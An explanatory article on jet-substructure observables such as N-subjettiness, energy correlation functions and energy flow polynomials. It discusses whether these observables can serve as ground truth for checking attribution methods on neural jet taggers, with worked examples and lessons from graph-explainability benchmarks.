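# Jet-substructure observables as ground truth for testing attribution methods

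## What do N-subjettiness and energy correlation functions measure in a jet?

An attribution method scores each part of a trained neural network's input for its contribution to the output. These scores are hard to check because nobody knows which parts of the input a network with millions of learned parameters actually used. Particle physics offers a partial way around this problem. Physicists have long sorted jets, which are sprays of particles, using quantities they designed themselves, including N-subjettiness and the energy correlation functions. *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (Patel and Ganguly, 2026) contrasts these quantities, which come from first principles and whose discriminating power theorists can calculate, with the black-box neural networks that now do the same job. If a network sorts jets well, the older quantities are at least a good guess at what an attribution method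 should find in it.

### Jets and their prongs

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons. Some collisions produce a high-energy quark, gluon (the particle that carries the force between quarks) or short-lived heavy particle. Before they can reach the detector, quarks and gluons radiate more quarks and gluons, which radiate in turn, until the cascade ends as a spray of ordinary particles flying in nearly the same direction. This spray is called a jet, and the particles in it are its constituents. The simulated jets in *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging* (Qu, Li and Qian, 2022) typically have 10 to 100 constituents, with an average of 30 to 50 depending on the type of jet.

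Two coordinates fix a constituent's direction. The azimuthal angle $\phi$ runs around the beam, and the rapidity $y$ grows as the direction tips from the perpendicular towards the beam line. The distance between constituents $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\Delta R_{ij} = \sqrt{(y_i-y_j)^2 + (\phi_i-\phi_j)^2}.$$

A clustering algorithm groups particles into a jet if they lie within roughly a chosen radius of a common axis. This radius is usually 0.8 for jets from heavy particles. LHC physicists mostly use transverse momentum $p_T$, the part of the momentum perpendicular to the beam, instead of energy, and give it in GeV. Below, "energy share" means $z_i$, constituent $i$'s share of the jet's total $p_T$.

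A jet's shape depends on the particle that started it. A light quark or a gluon usually produces a jet with one dense core of energy, or prong. These are called QCD jets, after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and they vastly outnumber all other jets. A W, Z or Higgs boson can decay into two quarks. A top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, which can then decay into two more quarks. If the heavy particle is slow, its decay products fly apart and form separate jets, but if it is fast, they stay close enough to form a single jet, with two prongs for a W, Z or Higgs boson and three for a top quark. Kumari and Sarkar (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers*, give the angle between a top quark's decay products as about $2m_t/p_T$, where $m_t$ is the top mass, about 173 GeV, and $p_T$ is the top quark's transverse momentum. The angle drops below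 0.8 at a $p_T$ of about 430 GeV, and beyond that point a single jet can hold all three quarks.

Mass alone cannot always distinguish a W jet from a QCD jet, because a QCD jet can also reach the W boson's mass of about 80 GeV. Thaler and Van Tilburg (2010), in *Identifying Boosted Objects with N-subjettiness*, pointed out that the two kinds of jet get their mass differently. A W jet's mass comes from two hard cores some distance apart, while a QCD jet usually has a single hard core and gains mass from soft splittings at large angles. An observable (a quantity computed from the jet's constituents by a fixed formula) that counts cores can therefore separate two jets of equal mass.

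Quark jets and gluon jets are harder to tell apart because both have one prong. Gluons carry a larger colour charge, the QCD counterpart of electric charge (the colour factors are 3 for gluons and 4/3 for quarks), so gluon jets contain more particles and spread more widely. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) warn in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* that, beyond the simplest level of approximation, whether a jet came from a quark or a gluon is not well defined, so even the labels for this task are ambiguous.

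### Taggers and the AUC

A tagger is a classifier that assigns a jet to the kind of particle it came from. There are three kinds of tagger, which differ in their input. The oldest take only observables, called expert variables in this role. The second kind takes an image. *The Machine Learning Landscape of Top Taggers* (Kasieczka, Plehn and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid of 40 by 40 pixels over the plane of rapidity and azimuth, where each pixel's brightness is the transverse momentum in that cell. Before the grid is filled, preprocessing centres the jet, rotates it so that its long axis always points the same way, and flips it so that the brightest part falls in one fixed corner. A typical QCD jet has around 40 constituents in such an image, so nearly all of the 1,600 pixels are blank. The third kind, now the standard, takes the constituents themselves as an unordered list, each with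 its momentum and direction and sometimes its charge, its particle type and the distance by which its track misses the collision point. Depending on the tagger, an attribution method therefore assigns scores to expert variables, pixels or particles.

The usual measure of a tagger's quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the tagger gives a random signal jet, such as a top jet, a higher score than a random background jet. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tagger has an AUC of 1. At an AUC of 0.98, the tagger ranks 2% of such pairs in the wrong order.

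An AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but an LHC search uses a strict one because background jets are so much more common than signal jets. Qu and colleagues therefore also report background rejection, which is the inverse of the fraction of background jets that pass a threshold set to keep a fixed share of signal jets, such as half. Taggers with similar AUCs can differ in background rejection. In Kumari and Sarkar's simulated search, the statistical significance of a signal differed by up to a factor of three between taggers with similar AUCs. An observable that adds almost nothing to the AUC may therefore still matter at the thresholds physicists use.

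### N-subjettiness

Thaler and Van Tilburg wanted a number that would tell how well $N$ directions account for a jet's energy. Place $N$ axes in the jet. For each constituent, take the distance to the nearest axis, and average these distances with the energy shares as weights:

$$\tau_N^{(\beta)} = \sum_i z_i \,\min\{\Delta R_{1,i}^{\beta},\dots,\Delta R_{N,i}^{\beta}\}.$$

Here $\Delta R_{A,i}$ is the distance from axis $A$ to constituent $i$, and the exponent $\beta$, which is 1 in the original definition, sets how heavily distant particles count. Thaler and Van Tilburg also divide by the jet radius, a factor that cancels in the ratios below. A $\tau_N$ close to zero means the energy lies along $N$ or fewer directions, while a large value means the jet has at least $N+1$ prongs.

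One might expect a small $\tau_2$ to identify two-prong jets. It does so poorly, because a narrow QCD jet has a small $\tau_2$ as well. A large $\tau_1$ is no better: a diffuse QCD jet has that too. But a diffuse QCD jet stays diffuse when it gets a second axis, and a W jet does not. The useful numbers are hence the ratios

$$\tau_{21}=\frac{\tau_2}{\tau_1},\qquad \tau_{32}=\frac{\tau_3}{\tau_2}.$$

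A small $\tau_{21}$ means that adding a second axis removes most of the distance left over with one axis, which indicates two prongs. A small $\tau_{32}$ similarly indicates three prongs, so $\tau_{32}$ is the standard N-subjettiness variable for top jets.

Two invented jets illustrate this, each with three constituents on a line so that distance is the difference in position. Jet A has 0.6 of its energy at position 0, 0.3 at position 0.4 and 0.1 at position 0.1, so it looks like two prongs with a little radiation between them. Jet B has 0.6 of its energy at position 0, 0.2 at position 0.1 and 0.2 at position 0.2, so it looks like one core with a fringe.

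With one axis, the best position in both jets is 0, where more than half of the energy sits. Jet A then has $\tau_1 = 0.3\times0.4 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.13$, and Jet B has $\tau_1 = 0.2\times0.1+0.2\times0.2 = 0.06$. In Jet A, the best position for a second axis is 0.4, which leaves only the small constituent at 0.1 off-axis, so $\tau_2 = 0.1\times0.1 = 0.01$. In Jet B, the second axis can sit on only one of the two fringe particles, and the other is 0.1 from the nearest axis, so $\tau_2 = 0.2\times0.1 = 0.02$. The ratio $\tau_{21}$ is about 0.08 for Jet A and 0.33 for Jet B.

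These values depend on how the axes are placed. The calculation above chose the positions that minimise $\tau_N$. Thaler and Van Tilburg considered this rule ideal but found it slow to compute, so they used a clustering algorithm to choose the axes. For well under one per cent of their jets, this gave a $\tau_N$ larger than $\tau_{N-1}$, which cannot happen under true minimisation. *Maximizing Boosted Top Identification by Minimizing N-subjettiness* (2011) replaced the clustering shortcut with the minimisation itself, which improved the tagging of top jets. If clustering places the axes in Jet A at the energy-weighted centres of its clusters, $\tau_{21}$ rises from 0.08 to about 0.11, even though the particles are unchanged. Any comparison of an attribution with $\tau_{21}$ therefore has to state which axes were used.

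### Energy correlation functions

Larkoski, Salam and Thaler (2013), in *Energy Correlation Functions for Jet Substructure*, got rid of the axes. Their functions run over groups of constituents and multiply the energies in a group by all the distances between its members. In the normalised form that Moult, Necib and Thaler (2016), in *New Angles on Energy Correlation Functions*, use, the two-point and three-point functions are

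$$e_2^{(\beta)}=\sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\,\Delta R_{ij}^{\beta},\qquad
e_3^{(\beta)}=\sum_{i<j<k} z_i z_j z_k\,(\Delta R_{ij}\,\Delta R_{ik}\,\Delta R_{jk})^{\beta}.$$

A term in $e_2$ is large only if its two constituents both carry substantial energy and are far apart. For Jet A, with $\beta=1$, the three pairs contribute 0.072, 0.006 and 0.009, for a total of 0.087. Most of this comes from the first pair, the two hard cores. For Jet B, the pairs contribute 0.012, 0.024 and 0.004, for a total of 0.040. On its own, $e_2$ measures how widely the energy is spread, so a broad one-prong jet could easily have the same value as Jet A.

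To count prongs one needs the next function up. Take a jet with exactly two narrow prongs and pick any three constituents. Either two of them share a prong, and the distance between them is tiny, or one of them is a soft stray with a tiny energy share. Every product in $e_3$ thus contains a small factor. The same reasoning holds for any number: with $N$ prongs, the function over groups of $N+1$ constituents is small compared with what the lower functions would lead one to expect. Larkoski and colleagues built their observables on this, as ratios of neighbouring functions. For two prongs their ratio is

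$$C_2=\frac{e_3}{(e_2)^2},\qquad\text{and a later rival is}\qquad D_2=\frac{e_3}{(e_2)^3}.$$

Both ratios, $e_3/e_2^2$ and $e_3/e_2^3$, should be small for two-prong jets. The invented jets show why the power of $e_2$ matters. Jet A has the larger $e_3$ only because it is wider. The two jets have the same $e_3/e_2^2$ but different $e_3/e_2^3$.

| Observable ($\beta=1$) | Jet A (two prongs) | Jet B (one prong) |
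|---|---|---|
| Number of constituents | 3 | 3 |
| $\tau_1$ | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| $\tau_2$ | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| $\tau_{21}$ | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| $e_2$ | 0.087 | 0.040 |
| $e_3$ | 0.00022 | 0.00005 |
| $C_2$ | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| $D_2$ | 0.33 | 0.75 |

$C_2$ is useful on real jets, which have dozens of constituents, so the tie in the table is partly an accident of the numbers. But it also has a general cause, which is that $C_2$ changes when all the angles in a jet shrink together and $D_2$ does not. Each term of $e_2$ contains one angle and each term of $e_3$ contains three. If all the angles halve, which is roughly what happens when the same heavy particle decays with twice the momentum, $C_2$ therefore halves while $D_2$ stays the same. *Power Counting to Better Jet Observables* (2014) analyzed how these functions scale and identified $D_2$ as the natural choice for telling two-prong from one-prong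 jets.

For three prongs the numerator has to be the four-point function $e_4$, which runs over groups of four constituents and multiplies all six distances within each group. The counterpart of $C_2$ is

$$C_3=\frac{e_4\,e_2}{(e_3)^2}.$$

Six distances are more than a top quark needs, since its decay does not have six separate angular scales. Moult and colleagues therefore generalised the functions so that each group contributes only its smallest distances. They write ${}_v e_n$ for a sum over groups of $n$ constituents in which only the $v$ smallest distances enter the product, and define

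$$N_3=\frac{{}_2e_4}{({}_1e_3)^2}.$$

In a jet with three clearly separate prongs, $N_3$ behaves like $\tau_{32}$ but does not require placing any axes. The two invented jets cannot meaningfully illustrate $C_3$, $N_3$ or $\tau_{32}$ because each has only three constituents, which makes $e_4$ and $\tau_3$ zero.

An energy correlation function, as used here, is a single number computed for each jet. In much of the theoretical literature, "energy correlator" refers to an average over many collisions, taken at fixed angles. Larkoski and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

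### Infrared and collinear safety

The functions $\tau_N$ and $e_n$ share a property that theorists prize. Add to a jet a particle of vanishing energy, in any direction, and their values do not change. Split one constituent into two that fly exactly parallel and share its energy, and again nothing changes. The first property is infrared safety, the second collinear safety. Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2017), in *Energy flow polynomials*, write them as two conditions on an observable $S$ of particles with momenta $p_1,\dots,p_M$:

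$$S(p_1,\dots,p_M)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}S(p_1,\dots,p_M,\varepsilon\,p_{M+1}),$$
$$S(p_1,\dots,p_M)=S(p_1,\dots,(1-\lambda)p_M,\lambda p_M)\quad\text{for all }0\le\lambda\le1.$$

QCD produces many soft and parallel particles, and an observable that is sensitive to them either has no well-defined value in the standard approximate calculations or requires extra care to compute. Detectors also miss very soft particles and cannot always separate two parallel ones, but these limits affect safe observables less.

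The simplest unsafe observable is the multiplicity, $M=\sum_i 1$, which counts the jet's constituents. If the large constituent of Jet A is split into two parallel halves of 0.3 each, the multiplicity rises from 3 to 4, while $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ keep the values in the table. The observable $p_TD=\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}$, often used in quark–gluon studies, is also unsafe. It is high when a few particles hold most of the momentum, and the same split lowers it from 0.68 to 0.53. Girth, the energy-weighted average distance from the jet's axis, is safe and amounts to $\tau_1$ with the axis fixed at the jet's centre.

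Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2018) note in *Energy Flow Networks* that a ratio of safe observables need not be safe, because division is discontinuous at zero. For example, if the two fringe particles of Jet B shrink from a share of 0.2 each to a millionth each, the jet is practically a single particle and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are both practically zero, yet $\tau_{21}$ is still one third. If the fringe has only one such particle, $\tau_{21}$ is zero. Moult and colleagues class $\tau_{21}$, $\tau_{32}$, $C_2$ and $D_2$ as "Sudakov safe", a weaker property which means that theorists can still calculate the distribution of their values, provided they first sum the effects of soft and parallel emissions to all orders.

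### Energy flow polynomials

So far the observables look like a list of good ideas, and a list can always lack an item. Komiske and colleagues supplied something more systematic in 2017. An energy flow polynomial corresponds to a drawing of dots and lines, a graph $G$. Each of its $N$ dots stands for a constituent and brings in an energy share; each line between two dots brings in the distance between the two constituents. Multiply everything, then sum over all ways of assigning the $M$ constituents to the dots:

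$$\mathrm{EFP}_G=\sum_{(a_1,\dots,a_N)}\Big(\prod_{\text{dots }k} z_{a_k}\Big)\Big(\prod_{\text{lines }k\ell}\Delta R_{a_k a_\ell}\Big).$$

Here $a_k$ is the constituent assigned to dot $k$, and the same constituent may be assigned to several dots. Two dots joined by one line give twice the two-point function $e_2$, because the sum counts each pair in both orders. A triangle gives six times $e_3$. Two dots joined by a double line give, to a good approximation for narrow jets, twice the jet's squared mass divided by its squared $p_T$. By that formula, Jet A would have a mass of about 81 GeV at a $p_T$ of 450 GeV, close to that of a W boson. Jet B would have a mass of 80 GeV at a $p_T$ of 1,000 GeV, so mass alone would barely distinguish the two jets.

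Each graph also determines the smallest number of separate prongs for which its polynomial is nonzero. This is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. A triangle needs three colours, so its polynomial is zero for fewer than three prongs. This is the same argument made earlier for $e_3$, in terms of colours.

What makes the family valuable is a theorem. The polynomials form a linear basis for the infrared- and collinear-safe observables: a weighted sum of them can approximate any safe observable $S$ as closely as one likes,

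$$S\simeq\sum_{G} s_G\,\mathrm{EFP}_G,$$

with ordinary numbers $s_G$ as weights. The full family is infinite, but only 1,000 polynomials have graphs with seven lines or fewer, and Komiske and colleagues found that manageable sets sufficed for common observables. For the testing of attribution this matters in a particular way. If what a network computes from a jet is safe, some weighted sum of known quantities comes close to it, even if no physicist ever gave that sum a name. But the expansion is not unique, since the basis is overcomplete, and several different sets of weights can describe the same function.

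A network can use unsafe quantities as well as safe ones. In 2018 Komiske and colleagues trained two related networks to tell quark jets from gluon jets. The Energy Flow Network can only represent safe functions, because it weights each particle's contribution by its energy; the other network has no such restriction. The unrestricted network generally did better, so unsafe information must help with this task. *Energy-Energy Flow Networks* (2025) also attributes a loss of performance in the safe network to the constraints that make it safe. A list of quantities a tagger might use therefore has to include multiplicity and related quantities alongside those that theorists prefer.

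### The networks and datasets that recur

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) applied to jet images were the first deep networks widely used for tagging. They slide small learned filters over the image, as in ordinary image recognition. Much of the early work on attribution for jets used CNNs or simpler networks given expert variables.

ParticleNet works directly on a jet's constituents instead of an image. It links each constituent to its nearest neighbours, updates the constituent's description using those neighbours, and repeats the step with new neighbours chosen by their learned descriptions. It then averages over all constituents to summarise the jet, and a small network computes the score from that summary. Vent and colleagues study a compact version with a 64-number summary and an AUC of 0.902 on quark and gluon jets.

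The Particle Transformer of Qu and colleagues uses attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words, to let every jet constituent draw on every other. It also computes four quantities for each pair of constituents and feeds them directly into the attention weights: the distance $\Delta$, the smaller of the two transverse momenta times that distance, the softer particle's share of the pair's momentum, and the pair's squared mass. The network therefore starts with numbers close to the individual terms of $e_2$, which matters when interpreting any later discovery of correlation functions inside it. CMS, one of the two large general-purpose experiments at the LHC, has since developed the design further. In Kumari and Sarkar's comparison of seven taggers, the original and its descendants extended the mass reach of the search by 400 GeV. A smaller version is easier to inspect closely.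 *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) trained one with about 1.3 million parameters on 200,000 jets and reached an AUC of 0.979 on top jets, against about 0.985 for the full-size network.

That AUC refers to the Top Quark Tagging reference dataset, which Kasieczka and colleagues used to compare taggers. It contains one million simulated top jets and one million QCD jets, all with a $p_T$ between 550 and 650 GeV, and stores the momenta of up to 200 constituents per jet. It includes only top jets whose decay quarks all lie within 0.8 of the jet axis, so each signal jet contains the products of a three-way decay. It omits charges, particle types and track displacements. A network trained on these jets therefore receives only momenta and directions, the same information used to compute $\tau_N$ and $e_n$.

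JetClass, which Qu and colleagues published along with the Particle Transformer, is far larger, with 100 million training jets in ten classes and a jet $p_T$ between 500 and 1,000 GeV. It also requires the decay products to lie inside the jet, but it adds each particle's charge and type, and the displacement of each charged particle's track. Displacement is critical for recognising jets that contain a bottom quark, as every top jet does. A network trained on all these inputs can therefore identify top jets partly by their displaced tracks, which N-subjettiness and the energy correlation functions don't measure.

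## Does an observable's known discriminating power tell us what a network uses?

A network that identifies top jets by their displaced tracks may rely little on $\tau_{32}$, however well $\tau_{32}$ separates top jets from QCD jets. Physicists know a great deal about jets, and for quark and gluon jets they can even calculate an observable's AUC by hand, but this discriminating power is a property of the jets and doesn't show whether a network uses the observable.

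### Quark and gluon jets: an AUC of 9/13

Quarks and gluons mostly radiate soft gluons at small angles. Let $z$ be an emission's share of the jet's momentum and $\theta$ its angle from the jet's core, in units of the jet radius. The leading-logarithmic approximation keeps only the largest logarithms at each order of the calculation. It treats emissions as independent and evenly spread over the plane with coordinates $\ln(1/\theta)$ and $\ln(1/z)$, as *Casimir Meets Poisson* (2017) illustrates. Their density is $2\alpha_s C/\pi$, where $\alpha_s$ is the strength of the strong force and $C$ is the colour factor of the particle that started the jet, which is $C_F=4/3$ for a quark and $C_A=3$ for a gluon.

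A single emission dominates $\tau_1$, so $\tau_1\approx z\theta^\beta$. A jet therefore has $\tau_1$ below some value $\tau$ only if no emission lands where $z\theta^\beta>\tau$. That region is a triangle of area $\ln^2\tau/(2\beta)$, and on average it holds $\alpha_s C\ln^2\tau/(\pi\beta)$ emissions. For independent emissions, the probability of finding none is the exponential of minus the average number. The fractions of quark and gluon jets below $\tau$ are then

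$$\Sigma_q(\tau)=\exp\!\Big[-\frac{\alpha_s C_F}{\pi\beta}\ln^2\tau\Big],\qquad
\Sigma_g(\tau)=\exp\!\Big[-\frac{\alpha_s C_A}{\pi\beta}\ln^2\tau\Big]=\big[\Sigma_q(\tau)\big]^{C_A/C_F}.$$

This relation, which *An Unorthodox Introduction to QCD* (2017) derives for students, goes by the name of Casimir scaling. The exponent $C_A/C_F$ is $9/4$. A cut on $\tau_1$ that keeps a fraction $x$ of the quark jets keeps $x^{9/4}$ of the gluon jets, so a cut that keeps half the quark jets lets through 21% of the gluon jets. With quark jets as the signal,

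$$\mathrm{AUC}=1-\int_0^1 x^{9/4}\,dx = 1-\frac{4}{13}=\frac{9}{13}\approx 0.69.$$

Many papers, among them *A Theory of Quark vs. Gluon Discrimination* (2019), quote the area $4/13\approx0.308$ instead, a convention in which zero is perfect.

Neither $\alpha_s$ nor $\beta$ appears in the answer. *Systematics of quark/gluon tagging* (2017) makes the general point that any observable whose quark and gluon distributions differ only through the colour factor has the same curve, whatever its formula. According to *Gaining (Mutual) Information about Quark/Gluon Discrimination* (2014), this explains why so many quark–gluon observables perform so similarly. The result is approximate. Corrections begin at the next order of logarithms, and *Looking inside jets* (2019) warns that their size differs between simulation programs. The limit does not apply to observables that count many emissions, because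 their quark and gluon distributions move further apart with every emission counted.

The universality is a problem for using these observables as ground truth for attribution. A tagger that reaches an AUC of 0.69 may have learned $\tau_1$, $e_2$ or girth, and we can't tell which from the AUC. *Power Counting to Better Jet Observables* notes that, with a suitable choice of axes, $\tau_1$ and $e_2$ have the same distribution even at the next logarithmic order.

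The known power does allow one inference. If a network clearly beats an observable, it must be using something else, perhaps in addition to that observable. The compact ParticleNet of Vent and colleagues has an AUC of 0.902, which is too high for $\tau_1$ alone to be a likely explanation. The same reasoning applies to individual scores. *A Theory of Quark vs. Gluon Discrimination* shows that, at this accuracy and with equal numbers of quark and gluon jets, every range of $\tau_1$ contains at least four quark jets for every nine gluon jets. A tagger using only $\tau_1$ can therefore be at most about 69% sure that a jet is a gluon jet, so one that is correctly 90% sure must be using other information.

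### Power counting and the choice of $D_2$

One-prong and two-prong jets differ more sharply, so a rougher argument suffices. In *Power Counting to Better Jet Observables*, Larkoski, Moult and Neill sort a jet's particles into soft ones, which have a tiny share $z_s$ and lie at a wide angle, and collinear ones, which have a sizeable share and lie at a tiny angle $\theta_c$ from each other. They then ask only which powers of $z_s$ and $\theta_c$ enter $e_2$ and $e_3$.

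For a one-prong jet, with $\beta=1$,

$$e_2\sim\theta_c+z_s,\qquad e_3\sim\theta_c^3+\theta_c z_s+z_s^2.$$

If soft particles contribute substantially to $e_2$, then $e_3\sim e_2^2$. If they are negligible in both $e_2$ and $e_3$, only the collinear terms remain and $e_3\sim e_2^3$. One-prong jets therefore lie between these two curves. In a two-prong jet, the angle $\theta_{12}$ between the prongs sets $e_2\sim\theta_{12}$. Three constituents contribute to $e_3$ mainly when two of them are in different prongs and the third is extra radiation. If the pair emits this radiation and it is soft, with share $z_{cs}$, it contributes $\theta_{12}^3z_{cs}$, which is much smaller than $e_2^3$. The analysis assumes that the other kinds of radiation contribute equally. The boundary between the two populations is the curve $e_3\sim e_2^3$, and the observable $D_2=e_3/e_2^3$ is constant along it.

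Curves of constant $C_2$ pass through both regions, so a single value of $C_2$ can belong to either type of jet. A tight cut on the jet's mass removes much of the overlap, which is why $C_2$ had looked good in earlier studies. For N-subjettiness, the argument gives only $\tau_2\sim\tau_1$ for one prong and $\tau_2\ll\tau_1$ for two. This is enough to justify using $\tau_{21}$, but not to draw as clean a boundary. Larkoski, Moult and Neill checked their predictions with two simulation programs, Pythia 8 and Herwig++, which must give the same scaling even where their detailed results differ.

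Power counting ranks observables but doesn't give their AUCs. It also doesn't help distinguish quarks from gluons, because their colour factors differ by a numerical constant rather than by a power of a small parameter. And an observable whose formula looks right may still perform poorly. Moult and colleagues report that $C_3$ is not a particularly good discriminant for top jets, while a more complicated observable derived from power counting does well.

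### How many numbers describe a jet?

We might avoid choosing between observables by measuring enough of them. A jet of $M$ particles with fixed masses has $3M$ momentum components, and conservation of energy and momentum removes four, leaving $3M-4$ independent numbers. Datta and Larkoski (2017), in *How Much Information is in a Jet?*, showed that $3M-4$ N-subjettiness variables with different $N$ and $\beta$ determine all of these numbers, except in special configurations such as two exactly parallel particles.

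Two particles are enough to see how. Let them carry shares $z$ and $1-z$ at a distance $\theta$, and put the axis at their momentum-weighted centre. Then

$$\tau_1^{(1)}=2z(1-z)\theta,\qquad \tau_1^{(2)}=z(1-z)\theta^2,$$

and two lines of algebra recover the jet:

$$\theta=\frac{2\tau_1^{(2)}}{\tau_1^{(1)}},\qquad z(1-z)=\frac{\big(\tau_1^{(1)}\big)^2}{4\tau_1^{(2)}}.$$

With $z=0.3$ and $\theta=0.4$, the observables are 0.168 and 0.0336, and the formulas return 0.4 and 0.21. Each further particle requires three more variables.

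Datta and Larkoski then trained networks to separate Z jets from QCD jets on 7.9 million simulated examples, always supplying the jet mass and adding N-subjettiness variables in steps. Performance rose until the network had the eight variables that describe four particles. The sets for five and six particles, with 11 and 14 variables, did not improve it further. A deeper network and a boosted decision tree levelled off at the same point. On a smaller sample simulated with Herwig, performance levelled off at three or four particles, so the exact number depends somewhat on the simulation. The mass and one standard ratio, such as $\tau_{21}$ or $D_2$, did about as well as the three-particle set.

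The finding concerns Z jets, and "complete" refers only to infrared- and collinear-safe information. *Simultaneous measurements of N-subjettiness observables in jets from gluons and light-flavour quarks* (2026) defines a complete set of observables as one that captures all such information once $M$ equals the number of particles, which excludes jet charge, for example. The paper measures 25 N-subjettiness variables, though 14 would suffice for six particles.

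If anything, completeness makes it harder to find out what a network uses. Because the eight variables fix the kinematics, $D_2$ is a function of them. A network given these variables could compute $D_2$ internally, and an attribution method would divide the credit among the eight inputs without identifying $D_2$. So the result shows how much information is enough, but not how a given network represents it.

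### A network with a known optimum

There is one setting in which theory predicts the weights a network should have. Kasieczka, Marzani and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Machine Learning Analytics for Jet Substructure*, modified N-subjettiness so that the best quark–gluon classifier became simple. They undo the clustering of a jet step by step, always following the branch with more momentum. Each step splits off a softer branch with share $z_i$ at angle $\Delta_i$. Sorting these by $z_i\Delta_i^\beta$, largest first, they define

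$$\mathcal{T}_N=\sum_{i\ge N} z_i\Big(\frac{\Delta_i}{R_0}\Big)^{\beta},$$

where $R_0$ is the jet radius. $\mathcal{T}_1$ thus includes every emission, $\mathcal{T}_2$ all but the largest, and so on.

The best possible classifier ranks jets by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the measured values for a gluon jet divided by that for a quark jet. At leading-logarithmic accuracy this ratio is

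$$\frac{p_g}{p_q}=\Big(\frac{C_A}{C_F}\Big)^{n}\exp\!\big[-(C_A-C_F)\,\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{T}_n)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a known function. Only the last variable, $\mathcal{T}_n$, appears in it. In the convention where 1 is perfect, the AUC is 0.692 for $\mathcal{T}_1$, 0.774 for $\mathcal{T}_2$ and 0.827 for $\mathcal{T}_3$. So $\mathcal{T}_1$ on its own has exactly the discriminating power derived above, and the best classifier with access to all three gives it no weight at all. I know of no shorter refutation of the step from power to use.

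Kasieczka and colleagues gave these variables to the smallest possible network, a perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Its weights show how it depends on each input, and the optimal weights are zero for every input except the last. With the squared logarithms of the variables as inputs, the training loss is lowest at exactly these weights, and a numerical solution gives the same result for plain logarithms. Perceptrons trained on a million artificial jets drawn from the leading-logarithmic formula learned the predicted weights.

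With the untransformed variables, training missed the optimum, although the perceptron could have given zero weight to the variables that the best classifier ignores. After a million jets, the fraction of gluon jets it let through was off by about 10% with three inputs and by more than 30% with five, over much of the range. After 16 million jets, the error was below 1%, but small weights remained on the variables it should have ignored. Using the variables instead of their logarithms therefore changed what the network depended on, even though both contain the same information.

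In a more realistic simulation, with jets from Pythia, a cut on $\mathcal{T}_n$ performed about as well as the perceptron only for small $n$, and a network with three hidden layers outperformed both. Zero weight on $\mathcal{T}_1$ is therefore no longer known to be the right answer, and the larger network has no single weight per input to inspect.

### Three claims about a tagger

Statements of three kinds are easy to run together when someone checks an attribution for a top tagger.

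| Claim | What it describes | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau_{32}$ separates top jets from QCD jets | the two populations of jets | theory, or the distributions in labelled jets |
| These constituents came from the top quark's decay | the history of one simulated jet | the simulator's record, from which physicists make a truth mask |
| This trained network depends on $\tau_{32}$ | one function with fixed weights | the weights, or the network's response to changed inputs |

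Both claims are about jets rather than networks, so two networks trained on the same jets can work in opposite ways while both claims stay true. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make a related distinction between understanding a model's inner workings and mapping them onto physical knowledge. They say the mapping first requires at least some understanding of the workings.

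A network depends on an expert variable if changing that input alone can change the output. But nobody can change $\tau_{21}$ alone in a network that takes constituents. Moving the second prong of the invented Jet A from 0.4 to 0.2 raises $\tau_{21}$ from 0.08 to 0.14, but it also lowers $\tau_1$ from 0.13 to 0.07 and $e_2$ from 0.087 to 0.045, and raises $D_2$ from 0.33 to 0.40. A change in the output could reflect any of these. To say that the network depends on $\tau_{21}$, one has to say what stays fixed. Conditional and interventional Shapley values also differ in this choice.

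### What went wrong with graph benchmarks

Researchers who study graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between points, ran into this problem with data they had built themselves. They planted a small pattern, such as a five-point "house", in a random graph, labeled points by their place in the pattern, and counted an explanation as correct if it recovered the pattern. *BAGEL* (2022) cautions that it is not always clear whether the model used such a ground truth. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting the true explanation to asking a trained model what it was thinking.

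*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) lists four ways that comparing explanations to ground truth can fail, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviews them. All four have counterparts in jets.

A network may answer "class 0" by default, unless it finds the pattern for class 1. It then never uses the pattern planted for class 0, and no sound explanation will recover that pattern. A top tagger could likewise label as QCD any jet that lacks three prongs. Quark jets are a harder case, because the evidence for a quark is the absence of radiation. In the derivation of Casimir scaling, a low $\tau_1$ means that no emission landed in the triangle. An attribution method that scores particles has no particle to which it can assign this evidence.

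Evidence may also be redundant. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, fed a trained network pieces of the house and found that the triangle at the top or the square at the bottom was usually enough to produce the right label, with about the same certainty as the whole house. An explanation that returned only the triangle would be accurate but would lose marks for omitting the rest of the house. A top tagger might similarly need only the two prongs of the W and the jet's mass, while the truth mask covers all three prongs.

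A trivial rule can sometimes score well without using the network. In some graph benchmarks, picking a point's nearest neighbours recovers much of the planted pattern. Ranking a jet's constituents by momentum would probably match a truth mask rather well too, since the decay products carry most of the momentum. Any test should therefore include a comparison with such a rule. The choice of agreement measure also matters. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that one popular explainer had an AUC of 0.98 for points at the house's shoulder, but an area under the precision–recall curve of only 0.51. The latter is a stricter measure when most links lie outside the pattern.

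Finally, the network may have learned the task badly, or its design may bias it towards other parts of the input. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023) showed that graph networks tend to use the links they are given even when ignoring them would give better predictions, so the fact that a network uses some information doesn't show that the information helps it. ParticleNet is a graph network.

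Removing the part of the input that an explanation highlights and watching the output does not establish what the network uses. If either of two patterns suffices for a class and a graph contains both, removing one changes nothing, even though the network responds to it. Faber and colleagues preferred better ground truth and built three benchmarks meant to avoid the pitfalls. According to Chaszczewicz, two explainers designed for graphs did poorly on these benchmarks, gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three.

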